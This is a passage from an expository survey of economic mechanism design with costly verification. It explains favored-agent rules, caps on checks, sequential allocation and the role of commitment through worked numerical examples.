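2. Otherwise, the principal compares him with the unfavored agents and checks whoever claims the highest net value. That agent gets the unit if his claim proves true.
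3. Everyone who has not yet won stays in the pool. The principal moves up to the favored agent with the next lowest floor, who faces the whole pool in the same way.
4. The last unit is the one that the agent with the highest floor gets by default.

Suppose there are two grants and three agents, whose values all lie between 0 and 1. Agent 1 costs 0.18 to check and the others cost 0.08, so the floors are 0.42, 0.32 and 0.32. Agent 3 claims 0.70 and agent 2 claims 0.45. Agent 3's net value of 0.62 exceeds both agent 2's floor and agent 2's net value of 0.37, so the principal checks agent 3 and gives him a grant. Agent 2 is still eligible for the second grant, but his net value is below agent 1's floor of 0.42, so agent 1 gets it unchecked, whatever he claims.

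The same outcome results if each agent's score is his net claim or his floor, whichever is higher. The agents with the n highest scores win, and the principal checks a winner only if that agent would have lost with his floor alone. With one unit, this is the favored-agent rule.

Agents can now be favored to different degrees. The most favored agent is displaced only if n others all claim more than his floor, while a single strong claim can displace the least favored. The table shows this for two units and three agents who each cost 0.08 to check. The agents are identical, so the principal can rank them in any order.

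| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with a value below 0.40 | 64% | 40% | 0% |
| Chance of winning overall | 78% | 69% | 53% |

The principal earns 1.148 from the two units together. It would earn 1.090 by always checking the two highest claims, and 1.000 by giving the units out at random.

Starting with agent 2 avoids an unnecessary check. Suppose the principal started instead with agent 1, who claimed 0.90, and agent 3 claimed 0.60. Agent 3's claim would set off a contest, and the principal would have to check agent 1. But agent 1 is not at risk of losing a unit, because one strong rival can take only one of the two. If the principal starts with agent 2, agent 3 wins a unit first and nobody is left to challenge agent 1.

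The floors don't depend on the number of units. A floor comes from comparing an unchecked award with a contest against a given rival, and that comparison is the same however the rival is determined. With two units, agent 1's relevant rival is the second-best of the other agents instead of the best.

The proof follows the one for a single unit, where the best choice was to give one agent the largest possible guarantee and the others none. With two units the guarantees can add up to 2, but no agent can win with probability greater than 1, so the principal also favors a second agent. Chua and colleagues show that the remaining choice splits into two single-unit problems. They then use a swap argument to show that the agent with the higher floor belongs in the safer position. They prove the result for two units in the published article and for any number in a 2019 working paper.

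They also show that the principal can make it easy for agents to see that honesty is their best choice. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Honesty isn't obviously dominant when all agents submit sealed claims, since a favored agent may win unchecked if he lies and may lose if he is honest. The principal can instead run the steps one at a time and ask an agent for a claim only when he can no longer win without a check. A lie then gets him nothing, so honesty is obviously dominant.

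The same rule assigns unpleasant jobs. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the example of a department that needs a chair when nobody wants to serve. Choosing one professor out of ten is the same as granting nine exemptions. By default, the job falls to the professor with the lowest floor, who escapes it only if his claim to an exemption is stronger than somebody else's score.

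### A fixed number of checks

A principal who pays for each check can make more of them when several claims are strong. In the example with three agents, the principal makes 0.96 checks on average but needs two checks 36 percent of the time, which a funder with only one reviewer can't do.

Erlanson and Kleiner replace the cost of each check with a cap on the number of checks. The principal has m units and can check at most k agents, at no cost. The agents' values are independent and have the same distribution. The cap matters only if k is smaller than m, since otherwise the principal can check every winner and always choose the best agents. For example, the cap doesn't affect a funder with one grant and one check, however many applicants it has.

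Suppose there are three agents, two units and one check, with the agents' values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the principal gave the units to the agents with the two highest claims, it could check only one of the winners. An agent with a value near 0 would have almost no chance of getting a unit if he were honest, but a good chance of escaping the check if he lied.

The principal could check the highest claim, give that agent a unit, and draw lots between the other two for the second unit. Nobody gains by lying, because a false claim changes the result only if it is the highest, and then the principal checks it. But the rule is stricter than it needs to be, because weak agents do well in the lottery and the principal could give them somewhat less without tempting them to lie.

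So the principal can sometimes give both units on merit. Suppose it sets a cutoff at 0.464. An agent who claims more than that wins if his claim is among the two highest. The principal checks one of these winners at random and allocates any remaining units by lottery among the agents below the cutoff. An honest weak agent wins 39 percent of the time through the lottery. If he claims 1 instead, he wins and escapes the check when at least one rival is also above the cutoff and the principal checks the other winner. This also happens 39 percent of the time.

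The best rule, which Erlanson and Kleiner call *merit-with-guarantee*, has two cutoffs. Solving their conditions for this example puts them at 0.350 and 0.453:

1. An agent who claims more than 0.453 wins if his claim is among the two highest, because there are two units.
2. An agent who claims between 0.350 and 0.453 wins at this stage only if his claim is the highest, because there is one check.
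3. The principal checks one of the winners so far. Anyone it catches lying gets nothing.
4. A lottery gives out whatever is left. The principal sets the odds so that every agent below the upper cutoff has a 34.8 percent chance of winning a unit this way.

| Rule | Expected value of the two winners |
|---|---|
| Lottery, no checks | 1.000 |
| Check the highest claim, draw lots for the other unit | 1.125 |
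| One cutoff, check one winner at random | 1.212 |
| Two cutoffs (the best rule with one check) | 1.223 |
| Two checks, so that the two best agents always win | 1.250 |

The second cutoff is always part of the best rule, but it adds little here. Most of the improvement comes from giving both units on merit when there are enough strong claims.

### Which win probabilities a capped principal can deliver

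Erlanson and Kleiner prove that no other rule does better by working only with win probabilities, as in their shorter proof of the favored-agent threshold. Here the number of checks, as well as the number of units, limits what the principal can promise.

Let φ be the guarantee. In the example, the expected number of winners worth more than x has three ceilings:

- 2 − 3x² + x³, because there are only two units and there may be fewer than two agents worth more than x.
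- 2 − 3φx, because agents worth less than x must win with probability φ.
- 1 − x³ + 3φ(1 − x), because an agent can win unchecked with probability at most φ, and the principal has only one check for all the wins beyond that.

The principal's payoff can't exceed the area under the lowest of these ceilings, and the best rule reaches that ceiling at every x. The guarantee sets the lowest ceiling when x is below 0.350, the check sets it between 0.350 and 0.453, and the number of units sets it above 0.453.

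A higher guarantee lowers the second ceiling and raises the third. Giving weak agents more leaves less for strong ones, but it also makes lying less attractive, so fewer checks are needed to deter it. In general, the best guarantee is at least (m − k)/n, where n is now the number of agents. Below that level, raising the guarantee always gives the principal better winners. In the example, this minimum is one third, and the best guarantee is slightly higher, at 0.348.

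Showing that an actual procedure delivers these probabilities is harder. The principal should check only agents who are about to win, so the number of useful checks varies with the claims, and so does the number of units left for the lottery. The simple version of Border's test, which covers only agents above a cutoff, is therefore not enough. Erlanson and Kleiner give an example with two agents who are each equally likely to be weak or strong. One unit is available when agent 1 is weak and agent 2 is strong, two are available in the opposite case, and otherwise there are none. Suppose the principal promises agent 1 a 25 percent chance at either value, and promises agent 2 a 25 percent chance when he is weak and 50 percent when he is strong. These promises pass the test at every cutoff. But a weak agent 1 and a strong agent 2 can win only when they are paired with each other, and then only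 one unit is available. The promises to these two types require 0.375 units on average, but only 0.25 are available. The proof therefore needs a stronger version of the test that covers every group of values.

The cap can also give an agent who has seen all the other claims a reason to lie, which he would not have under the favored-agent rule. If an agent worth 0.1 knows that both his rivals are above 0.453, he knows that nothing will be left for the lottery, so he should claim 1 and hope that someone else is checked. Erlanson and Kleiner show that no redesign of the best rule removes this problem. A principal with a fixed number of checks therefore has to keep the claims secret until every agent has made one.

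### What another check is worth

The first check in the example raises the payoff by 0.223 and the second by 0.027. The same formulas give a similar pattern for four agents and three units.

| Checks available | Three agents, two units | Four agents, three units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 1 | 1.223 | 1.739 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.794 |
| 3 | – | 1.800 |

The first check is so valuable because every agent risks being checked, even though only one can be. Once weak agents no longer want to lie, a second check only lets the principal shrink the lottery a little. These examples are small, and they assume that checks are perfect and that a caught liar loses everything. If liars sometimes escaped detection or kept part of the benefit, as in the earlier sections, one check would deter less.

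Erlanson and Kleiner leave open how many checks a principal should buy in advance if each one has a price. The table shows the best number for the two examples. At 0.08 per check, the principal should buy one check in both. With three agents, the principal then earns 1.143, compared with 1.148 if it pays for each check only when the need arises.

The rigidity of the cap also makes little difference. If the principal could make one check on average, with two in some cases and none in others, its best rule would be Chua and colleagues' rule with a claim cutoff of 0.382 instead of 0.40. The two winners would be worth 1.227 on average, compared with 1.223 under the rigid cap. A principal who handles many such cases in a row could move checks between them, which raises questions of timing that don't arise in a single round of claims.

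### When only some sets of winners are allowed

Suppose a funder has $100,000. Project A needs all of it, and projects B and C need half each. The funder can choose A alone or B and C together, so it can no longer just pick the projects with the highest scores.

*Mechanisms with Evidence* has a theorem covering such cases, although its examples include no budgets or quotas. The principal chooses from any finite list of outcomes. In each outcome, every agent either wins or loses, and the principal's payoff is the sum of the winners' values. Values are independent, each agent has finitely many possible values, and each check has a cost. The best rule gives every agent the same score as before, either his net claim or his floor, and chooses the permitted outcome with the highest total score.

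The theorem relies on translating the problem into one without checks, where agents can show evidence instead. An agent with the lowest possible value has nothing to show, and every other agent can prove his value. From each agent who wins, the principal gains that agent's value minus c, plus a bonus if the value is the lowest possible. The bonus represents the checks that the principal saves by guaranteeing such an agent a better chance of winning. Agents with low values do better by showing nothing, and the principal treats everyone who shows nothing as having the average value of that group.

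That average is the floor. In the running example, an agent with a value below 0.40 is worth 0.20 on average, or 0.12 after subtracting the checking cost of 0.08. Raising his guarantee by one percentage point saves one percent of that cost, but gives him an extra win only when his value is low, which happens 40 percent of the time. Each extra win therefore saves 0.08/0.40 = 0.20, so the floor is 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32.

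The floor is what an unchecked weak agent is worth to the principal, including the savings on checks. Scores can therefore be added up, and the principal's expected payoff, after paying for checks, equals the average total score of the winners.

Suppose A's value is between 0 and 2, B's and C's are between 0 and 1, and each costs 0.08 to check. The floors are 0.49 for A and 0.32 each for B and C. A has the highest floor, but B's and C's floors add up to 0.64, so the funder favors them as a set and they win by default. A has to claim more than 0.72 to challenge them.

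Suppose that A claims 0.90, B claims 0.60 and C claims 0.10. A scores 0.82. B scores 0.52 and C gets his floor of 0.32, for a total of 0.84, so B and C win. B needed his claim to win, because the two floors alone total less than A's score, so the principal checks him. It doesn't check C, who would have won whatever he claimed. C's project is nearly worthless, but he gets money because he is paired with B, whose project is good.

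Quotas work the same way. In the example with two identical units and three agents, suppose that agents 1 and 2 belong to the same laboratory, which may receive only one unit. Agent 3 then always receives a unit, and the other two compete for the remaining one as in the running example. The principal gets 0.500 from agent 3 and 0.608 from the other unit, for a total of 1.108, which is 0.040 less than without the quota.

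A yes-or-no decision about a public project is an extreme case, since every agent gets the same outcome, even though some may want the project and others may oppose it. *Mechanisms with Evidence* covers this case as long as supporters always have higher values than opponents. The principal subtracts the checking cost from each supporter's claimed value and raises the result to a floor if it is lower. For each opponent, the principal moves the claimed value toward zero by the checking cost and lowers the result to a ceiling if it is higher. The principal carries out the project if the sum of these adjusted values is positive.

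The theorem covers complementary projects only in part. The principal can attach a fixed bonus to certain outcomes, for instance when two projects that could share a telescope both win. But if the value of one project depends on how good the other turns out to be, the payoff is no longer a sum of separate values and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem also doesn't cover a fixed number of checks, so the best rule for a funder with a budget and a single reviewer remains unknown.

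With many projects of different sizes, finding the best set within a budget is the *knapsack problem*, which can take a computer a very long time to solve exactly. The principal can instead use a shortcut, such as funding projects in order of score per dollar, highest first, until the money runs out. Agents stay honest if a higher score never turns a winner into a loser and the principal checks every winner who would have lost with his floor alone. Because the payoff equals the total score, a shortcut that always reaches at least 90 percent of the best total also earns at least 90 percent of the best payoff.

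### Searching for a good set when nobody makes claims

Computer scientists have studied a related problem without agents. In 2018 Sahil Singla extended Weitzman's search in work on what he called the price of information. The searcher still pays to open boxes, but she keeps a set of opened boxes that satisfies a constraint instead of just one. No agent makes claims or has a stake in which boxes are chosen, so the results give no guidance on how to keep agents honest.

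The analysis also uses scores, but it caps them, whereas the principal's rule sets a floor. A box's score is its reward or its reservation price z, whichever is lower. z is set so that the average amount by which the reward exceeds it equals the cost of opening the box, so the cap accounts for that cost. No strategy can earn more than the average total score of the best permitted set.

When the searcher may keep any n boxes, she can reach this limit. She follows Weitzman's rule, except that she stops only when she has n rewards that all exceed the reservation price of every closed box. If she can keep two of three boxes like the agents in the running example, with an opening cost of 0.08, she earns 1.016. With the same values and costs, the principal earns 1.148, even though its agents would lie if they could gain by it, because it can use their claims to decide whom to check and can also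 give a unit away without checking.

Under other constraints, the searcher may get less than the best total. Suppose she can keep either A alone or B and C together, and that the scores are 0.60 for A and 0.55 each for B and C. A *greedy* method, which always takes the highest score that still fits, picks A and gets 0.60, while B and C would have given 1.10. With this kind of constraint, greedy choice always gets at least half of the best total, because each pick rules out at most two others. Singla showed that a greedy method keeps its guarantee when the searcher has to pay for information. Gupta, Jiang, Scully and Singla later extended this result to inspections with several paid steps.

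A guarantee of one half means that the searcher's average payoff, net of inspection costs, is at least half that of the best possible search strategy, whatever the distributions and costs. It does not mean that she gets at least half of what she would earn if she could see every reward for free. One half is the worst case, and a greedy method often does much better.

The searcher needs such guarantees even with unlimited computing power to rank the sets, because she has to pay to find out what is in them. The principal reads every agent's claim for free and pays only to keep the claims honest. Under a price per check, it can therefore choose the best set exactly, as long as it can compute which set that is.

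## Claims that arrive over time

Every rule so far has let the principal compare all the claims before it decides. A firm that hires as applications come in can't do this, because a good applicant will have taken another job by the time the last one applies. Epitropou and Vohra (2019), in *Dynamic Mechanisms with Verification*, study the allocation of a single good when agents arrive one at a time. The principal must decide whether to give an agent the good when he arrives, and can't return to him later. Checks are perfect and cost c each, and an agent caught lying gets nothing.

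### One good and a price per check

Suppose the two agents of the running example arrive one after the other. If the first doesn't get the good, the second gets it unchecked, because the principal has no other use for it. Waiting for the second agent is worth 0.5 on average. The principal should give the good to the first agent only if that agent's net value is above 0.5, so the agent must claim more than 0.58 and be checked. This earns the principal 0.588 on average.

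The cutoff for a claim is always the value of waiting plus the cost of a check. With three agents, passing over the first leaves the two-agent problem, which is worth 0.588, so the first agent must claim more than 0.668. The cutoff falls as the end approaches because there are fewer chances left for a good agent to arrive.

| Number of agents | Claim the first agent needs | Payoff, one at a time | Payoff, all claims at once |
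|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.580 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 0.668 | 0.643 | 0.676 |
| 5 | 0.762 | 0.710 | 0.754 |
| 10 | 0.856 | 0.787 | 0.829 |

The last agent now plays the role of the favored agent, but his rival's claim has to pass a threshold of 0.58, compared with 0.40 when the principal could see both claims. The threshold is higher because choosing the rival now means turning the last agent away without hearing from him, whereas before, the favored agent could still win after his rival passed the threshold.

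Being last can be a disadvantage. With ten agents, the first wins 14 percent of the time, the last 8 percent, and the next to last only 6 percent.

When the agents differ, the principal should give the good to an early agent unchecked if his floor, t* − c, is higher than the value of waiting. Suppose the first agent is worth between 0.4 and 1, which gives him a floor of 0.63. If one or two ordinary agents are still to come, waiting is worth at most 0.588, so the principal should give him the good without a check. If three are still to come, waiting is worth 0.643, so he has to claim more than 0.723 and pass a check to get the good.

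Epitropou and Vohra prove that the principal can always earn at least half of what it would earn if it saw all the claims at once. It can do this by taking the best rule for that case and halving every agent's chances of winning and of being checked. Agents stay honest because both sides of the honesty condition are halved. The rule still works when agents arrive one at a time, because earlier agents take the good at most half the time and no later agent needs more than a half chance of winning. Half is the worst case, and in the table the principal loses at most 6 percent.

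They also solve the case in which checks are free but come after the award, and a caught liar loses only the share d. With d = 0.75, the first of two agents to arrive gets the good if he is worth more than 0.5, and a quarter of the time if he isn't. The principal earns 0.594, compared with 0.650 when both agents are present together. With more agents, the payoff rises toward 0.667, the ceiling z* from the all-at-once model. Three agents present together reach it exactly, while ten arriving in turn yield 0.666.

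### Valuing a check that the principal can use only once

A principal with a fixed number of checks has another reason to hesitate, because a check used on one agent isn't available for the next. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (Taori, 2026) studies a firm that fills several identical positions from a stream of applicants. Checks are free, but the firm has fewer of them than it has positions.

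The smallest example has two agents, one unit and one check, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. It is easiest to work backward:

1. If the unit is still there when the second agent arrives, he gets it whatever he is worth, which is 0.5 on average. The check is useless by then.
2. The first agent should therefore get the unit if he is worth more than 0.5, and the principal uses the check to confirm this.
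3. Half the time he clears this cutoff, and he is then worth 0.75 on average. Otherwise the second agent gets the unit. The principal earns the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625.

Without the check, it would earn 0.5. So the check is worth 0.125 when the first agent arrives and nothing once he has left.

Now there are three agents and two units, but still one check. The principal can give the first agent a unit unchecked, which brings 0.5 on average and leaves the problem just solved, for a total of 1.125. Or the principal can check him if he claims more than 0.5. If he claims that much, his unit brings 0.75 on average and the other goes to a later agent unchecked, for a total of 1.25. If he doesn't, both later agents get units, for a total of 1. The average is again 1.125.

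The two plans earn the same because the principal has to allocate one unit without a check under either plan. The check lets the principal turn down one weak agent in favor of an average one, and it doesn't matter whether the weak agent is the first or the second.

Taori proves that this holds in general. The best way to treat an arriving agent depends only on how many agents are still to come and how many units and checks are left. The principal gives him a unit unchecked with some probability, whatever he claims. Otherwise, the principal checks him if his claim is above the cutoff and turns him away if it is below. The cutoff is the value of continuing with the current units and checks, minus the value of continuing with one fewer of each. While units outnumber checks, the principal does equally well with any probability of an unchecked award. Once the two numbers are equal, that probability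 must be zero, because an unchecked award would leave the principal with a check it can't use.

A firm with ten positions and four checks could therefore hire the first six applicants unseen and start reading applications after that. This is optimal only because the applicants all look the same in advance. If the first of the three agents in the example were instead equally likely to have any value up to 0.8, checking him against the cutoff would earn more (1.056) than giving him a unit unchecked (1.025).

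The cutoff rises with the number of agents still to come and falls with the number of units or checks left. With three agents and two units, the cutoff is 0.5 if the principal has one check and 0.375 if the principal has two. The table compares the payoffs in this example with those from the capped model in which all claims are present at once.

| Checks available | All claims at once | One at a time |
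|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.223 | 1.125 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.195 |

When the agents arrive in turn, the first check adds much less, because it no longer deters all of them at once, and the second adds more. Part of the difference comes from Taori's requirement that honesty be an agent's best choice in every situation, even when the agent knows that the checks have run out. A principal that hid how many checks remained might deter more lies with the same number of checks, but Taori leaves that case to future work.

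### When the goods arrive at random too

Housing authorities and grant agencies don't know when the next apartment or funding will arrive. In *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, Chen and Li (2026) let both agents and goods arrive at random. The principal can keep agents in a queue or goods in stock, and it maximizes its long-run average payoff, which is reduced for every unit of time that an agent or good waits. Chen and Li assume that the principal never holds both at once, so a good that arrives while agents are waiting goes to one of them immediately or to nobody. They acknowledge that holding both might sometimes increase the payoff, but a housing authority could hardly leave apartments empty while families wait.

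The best rule uses a series of cutoffs:

- When agents are waiting, the cutoff for joining them rises with the length of the queue. If the weakest agent in the queue is below the cutoff for one more place, a newcomer with a higher claim takes his place.
- When goods are in stock, an arriving agent gets one if his claim is above a cutoff, which falls as the stock grows.
- A good that arrives goes to the waiting agent with the highest claim.

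The principal checks an agent only when that agent is about to receive a good. Checking agents when they join the queue could waste a check on someone whom a newcomer with a stronger claim later displaces.

For example, suppose one grant arrives per month on average, the money can't be saved, and each waiting applicant costs the funder 0.4 a month. Values and checking costs are as in the running example. An applicant who finds the queue empty must claim at least 0.48, which covers the cost of the expected wait and the check. Chen and Li's bound on queue length implies that the funder never keeps more than three applicants waiting.

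This rule, which gives goods only to agents who have been checked, is optimal only under certain conditions. When goods can't be stored, Chen and Li's condition in effect requires an agent's floor to be no higher than the cost of keeping him until the next good arrives. The example meets this condition, with a floor of 0.32 and a cost of 0.40. When goods can be stored, the floor must be zero or less, so there must be some agents who would do harm if given a good.

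Unchecked awards can reappear in very large markets. If four goods arrive for every five agents of the running example, the cutoff in the limit is 0.40, the same t* as under the favored-agent rule. Agents above the cutoff always get a good and are checked half the time, while agents below it get a good half the time, without a check.

### One agent who keeps proposing projects

In all of these models, an agent makes one claim and leaves. An agent who stays has more to lose, and the principal can use this to discipline him. Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, give the example of a board that relies on its chief executive to find a company to buy. The executive may want a deal even if it is a bad one. They mention Hewlett-Packard's 2011 purchase of Autonomy for $11 billion, of which it later wrote off $8.8 billion. Shareholders alleged that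 the board had rushed its review of Autonomy, reportedly spending only six hours on the finances.

In the model, the agent finds one new project per period, and its quality is either high or low. The principal can accept only one project in total. The agent gains 1 when the principal accepts a project of either quality, and both sides prefer to gain sooner. If checks cost no more than a high-quality project is worth and there is no outside time limit, the best rule sets a deadline. Before the deadline, the principal accepts only projects that the agent claims are high-quality, and it checks some of those claims. If it catches a lie, it never accepts a project from him. At the deadline, it accepts whatever project he has.

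Suppose a good project is worth 1, a bad one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely. A check costs 0.5, and a gain next period counts for 80 percent of a gain now. The deadline is then the fourth period.

| Period | What an honest agent with a bad project expects | How often the principal checks a claim of high quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.688 | 31.2% |
| 2 | 0.720 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.800 | 20% |
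| 4 | 1 | Never |

In period 3, an agent with a bad project can be sure of acceptance in period 4, which is worth 0.8 to him now. If he lies, he gains 1 unless the principal checks him, so a 20 percent chance of a check is just enough to keep him honest. In period 2 the deadline is further away, so he has less to lose if he is caught, and the principal must check more often.

The principal earns 0.698 under this rule. It would earn 0.5 by accepting the first project unseen, and 0.417 by waiting for a good project and checking every claim. If it could see quality for free, it would earn 0.833. The deadline sometimes forces it to accept a bad project, but the promise of eventual acceptance makes the agent willing to wait.

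Unlike in the one-shot model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, checks can be worth using even when one check costs more than the best project is worth. Suppose a check costs 1.2 and a gain next period counts for 90 percent of the same gain now. In period 1, the principal makes no checks. It accepts a claim to have a good project 83 percent of the time and otherwise ends the relationship permanently. It checks 14.5 percent of such claims in period 2 and 10 percent in period 3, and accepts anything in period 4. This earns 0.738, while the best rule without checks earns 0.709. The checks in periods 2 and 3 allow the principal to guarantee acceptance to honest agents with good projects in those periods. This gives the agent more reason to wait, so the principal can accept more of his early claims without tempting him to lie.

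Checking increases over time, rather than declining, if time is short and bad projects do harm. Suppose the principal loses 1 from a bad project, the agent has only two periods, and the other numbers are as in the first example. The principal then won't accept a bad project even at the end, so it has to check every claim in period 2. In period 1, an honest agent has only an even chance of finding a good project later. That chance is worth 0.4 to him now, so the principal checks 60 percent of claims in period 1. Checking increases because the agent has less to lose as the end approaches, whereas with a promised acceptance he had more.

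Li and Libgober cite evidence that boards monitor chief executives less over time. This fits the main case, but boards may also monitor less because they have come to trust an executive or because they face one who has gained power over them.

Permanent exclusion also hurts the principal, which gives up any future project. If the two sides can renegotiate, then after a lie the best rule restarts from its first period, and checking still declines over time. The next section covers which threats a principal can be trusted to carry out.

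### Future treatment when several agents return

When several agents compete in every round, a principal can sometimes do without checks. *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (2024) uses *promised utility*, a running account of how much each agent can expect from future rounds. An agent who gets the good today after a high claim can expect less later, so he saves his high claims for the rounds in which he needs the good most. This works because the principal wants to help the agents who benefit most. It would be less useful to a funder whose applicants want the grant equally badly every time.

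The planner also needs to know how likely each agent's different needs are. In the audit model of Dai and colleagues, the planner doesn't know this. A rough calculation explains why the number of audits in that model grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If an agent gains at most one round's benefit by lying and loses a share of every remaining round if excluded, an audit probability of about one divided by the number of rounds left is enough to deter lying. Adding these probabilities over all rounds gives a logarithm, with most of the audits near the end.

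To set the punishment, the planner must estimate how much each agent would gain if everyone were honest. Dai and colleagues let agents flag an estimate they believe is biased, and prove that doing so is in their interest.

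## Whether the principal must commit to its checking rule

Suppose agent 2 in the running example claims 0.9 and agent 1 claims 0.6. Under the favored-agent rule, the principal must spend 0.08 to check agent 2. But both agents have reason to be honest under the rule, so the principal already knows what the check will show. It would rather skip the check and give agent 2 the good. If agent 2 foresees this, he will claim 0.9 whatever his true value is.

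Every rule so far that uses checks has this problem, and papers usually avoid it by assuming that the principal commits to its inspection policy in advance. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025), for example, makes this assumption for a principal that can inspect options itself or ask an agent to propose one.

### What the principal has to promise

The favored-agent rule contains three promises that the principal may later want to break:

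- **To check.** If the agents are honest, skipping every check raises the principal's payoff from 0.608 to 0.656.
- **To turn away a liar.** Suppose agent 2 is worth 0.35 but claims 0.5, and agent 1 then admits to being worth 0.1. The check exposes agent 2, but he is still the better choice. If the principal forgives him, he was right to lie, because an honest agent 2 worth 0.35 never wins.
- **To ignore the favored agent's claim below the threshold.** If agent 1 claims 0.05 and agent 2 claims 0.35, the principal would like to switch to agent 2. But agent 1 won't admit to a low value if the admission can cost him the good.

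Erlanson and Kleiner draw similar distinctions for a yes-or-no decision. The principal in their model must promise to verify claims even though it never finds a lie, to distort its decision, and to penalize liars.

The promise to ignore agent 1's claim is the easiest to keep, because the principal can wait to ask him until agent 2 has cleared the threshold.

A principal is tempted to break its promise to turn away a liar only when the liar is still the best choice. Halac and Yared separate this promise from the promise to check, in a model where an agent chooses an action within limits set by the principal. If audits are cheap, the best rule is a threshold with an escape clause. The agent can choose any action up to the threshold, or request an audit and get the efficient action if the threshold is too restrictive for him. If audits are expensive, the principal may prefer to audit only intermediate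 actions. But a principal that can't commit to inefficient actions after an audit should always use the threshold with an escape clause, so losing this promise makes the best rule simpler.

The promise to check is harder, because keeping it costs money every time and never changes who wins.

### What the principal earns without commitment

A principal that can't make any of these promises can still ignore the claims and investigate for itself. This is Doval's search problem, with two boxes that the searcher may take unopened. In the running example, the principal should check one agent and then act on what it finds:

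1. If he is worth less than 0.4, it gives the good to the other agent unchecked.
2. If he is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, it checks the other agent too and picks the better one.
3. If he is worth more than 0.6, it gives him the good.

The principal earns 0.549 on average. It makes twice as many checks as under the favored-agent rule, yet picks a slightly worse winner. This outcome is an equilibrium because agents have no reason to be honest if the principal ignores their claims, and the principal has no reason to listen if they all claim 1.

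The principal can always get 0.549 in this way, but other equilibria can give it more. Strong agents benefit from a check and weak ones don't, so even a principal without commitment can learn something by asking who wants one. Suppose it asks only agent 2. He says yes if he is worth more than 0.4, and no if he is worth between 0.15 and 0.4. If he is worth less than 0.15, he lies and says yes. If he says no, the principal gives the good to agent 1 without a check. If he says yes, the principal checks him and continues as above.

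If agent 2 is worth less than 0.4, he loses whatever he says, so he is willing to answer this way. The principal is willing to check after a yes because one in five yes answers comes from an agent who is nearly worthless. It earns 0.592 on average by checking, compared with 0.575 by giving agent 2 the resource unchecked. The principal avoids a check whenever agent 2 says no, which raises its payoff to 0.569.

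| | Checks per award | Average value of the winner | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored-agent rule with commitment | 0.60 | 0.656 | 0.608 |
| No commitment, agent 2 says whether he wants a check | 0.95 | 0.645 | 0.569 |
| No commitment, principal ignores all claims | 1.20 | 0.645 | 0.549 |

This equilibrium is fragile because it requires the worst agents to lie and slightly better ones to tell the truth, even though both groups are indifferent between the two. The principal may earn more than 0.569 in other equilibria, but cannot earn 0.608 in any of them. A rule that earns the principal 0.608 only checks agents who then win. Since these checks never change who wins, a principal free to skip them would do so.

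### When agents can prove their claims

The conclusion is very different if agents have evidence they can show for free. *Mechanisms with Evidence* proves that in a broad class of such problems, the principal does just as well without commitment as with it.

Suppose each of the two agents has an 80 percent chance of holding documents that prove his value, whatever that value is, and otherwise can prove nothing. The principal makes no promises and gives the good to the agent with the higher expected value, given what each has shown. An agent whose documents prove a low value hides them to pass for someone who has none. The principal knows this, so it treats a silent agent as having the average value of everyone who stays silent, which is 0.309. Agents with documents therefore show them only if their value is above 0.309. The principal earns 0.621 on average.

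Could it earn more by committing to a rule? There are three kinds of agents to consider:

- An agent who proves his value leaves the principal nothing more to learn about him.
- A silent agent worth 0.7 is better than the principal thinks. Both would like him to stand out, but he has no documents, and a promise can't create them.
- A silent agent worth 0.1 may have documents. The principal could get him to show them by promising him a better chance of winning. But the principal only wants to identify him so that it can choose him less often.

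The same agent gets the resource whether or not the principal can commit to a rule, so the principal would gain nothing from commitment. Under the best rule with commitment, agents show all their documents because the principal has promised to disregard the damaging ones. Without commitment, they withhold the damaging ones.

In most problems with private information, commitment matters because the principal treats some people worse than it would like to, to discourage others from imitating them. For example, an insurer may offer safe customers only partial coverage so that risky customers won't pose as safe ones. Once a customer has revealed himself to be safe, both sides would prefer full coverage. When agents can present evidence, an agent who lacks the right document can't imitate one who has it, so the principal doesn't need to treat anyone worse to prevent imitation.

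The theorem requires the agents' values to be independent and the principal's payoff to be a sum with one term for each agent. A change in an agent's value must also either leave his ranking of the outcomes unchanged or exactly reverse it. Competition for a single good meets this last condition because every agent wants to win, whatever his value.

When agents' values are correlated, the principal may still not need commitment, but an agent might act differently if he knew what the others know. *Supplement to “Mechanisms with Evidence”* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) gives an example in which agent 1's value is low, middling or high, and he can prove it only if it is middling. If he shows no evidence, his value is almost certainly low when agent 2's is low, and almost certainly high when agent 2's is high. The principal therefore prefers an agent 1 who shows no evidence to an agent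 2 with a high value. An agent 1 with a middling value shows his evidence because he thinks agent 2's value is probably low, but he would hide it if he knew that agent 2's value was high. The principal still does as well as it would with commitment, as long as agent 1 doesn't learn agent 2's value.

Earlier results covered a single agent. Glazer and Rubinstein showed in 2004 that a principal does not need to commit if it accepts or rejects an agent's request and can check only one of several facts about him. Sher extended this in 2011 to principals with more than two options. Hart, Kremer and Perry relaxed Sher's condition on the principal's preferences in 2017 and showed how to identify the equilibrium that is best for the principal.

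### What the evidence result says about costly checks

*Mechanisms with Evidence* also translates the favored-agent problem into one with evidence, as described in the discussion of permitted sets of winners. This translation doesn't imply that the principal can also do without commitment in the favored-agent problem.

The translation changes the principal's payoffs. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be worth 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a check costs 0.08. In the translated problem, the principal gains 0.22 from an agent worth 0.3, after subtracting the cost of a check. The principal gains 0.42 from an agent worth 0.1, because the translation also adds a bonus of 0.40 for the checks the principal saves.

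A principal with these payoffs would choose the right winners without any commitment. But the real principal gains only 0.1 from the weakest agent. The bonus reflects savings on checking agents with higher values, who need less checking if the weakest agent is content. Once the claims are in, the real principal has no reason to count those savings or to check a claim it already believes.

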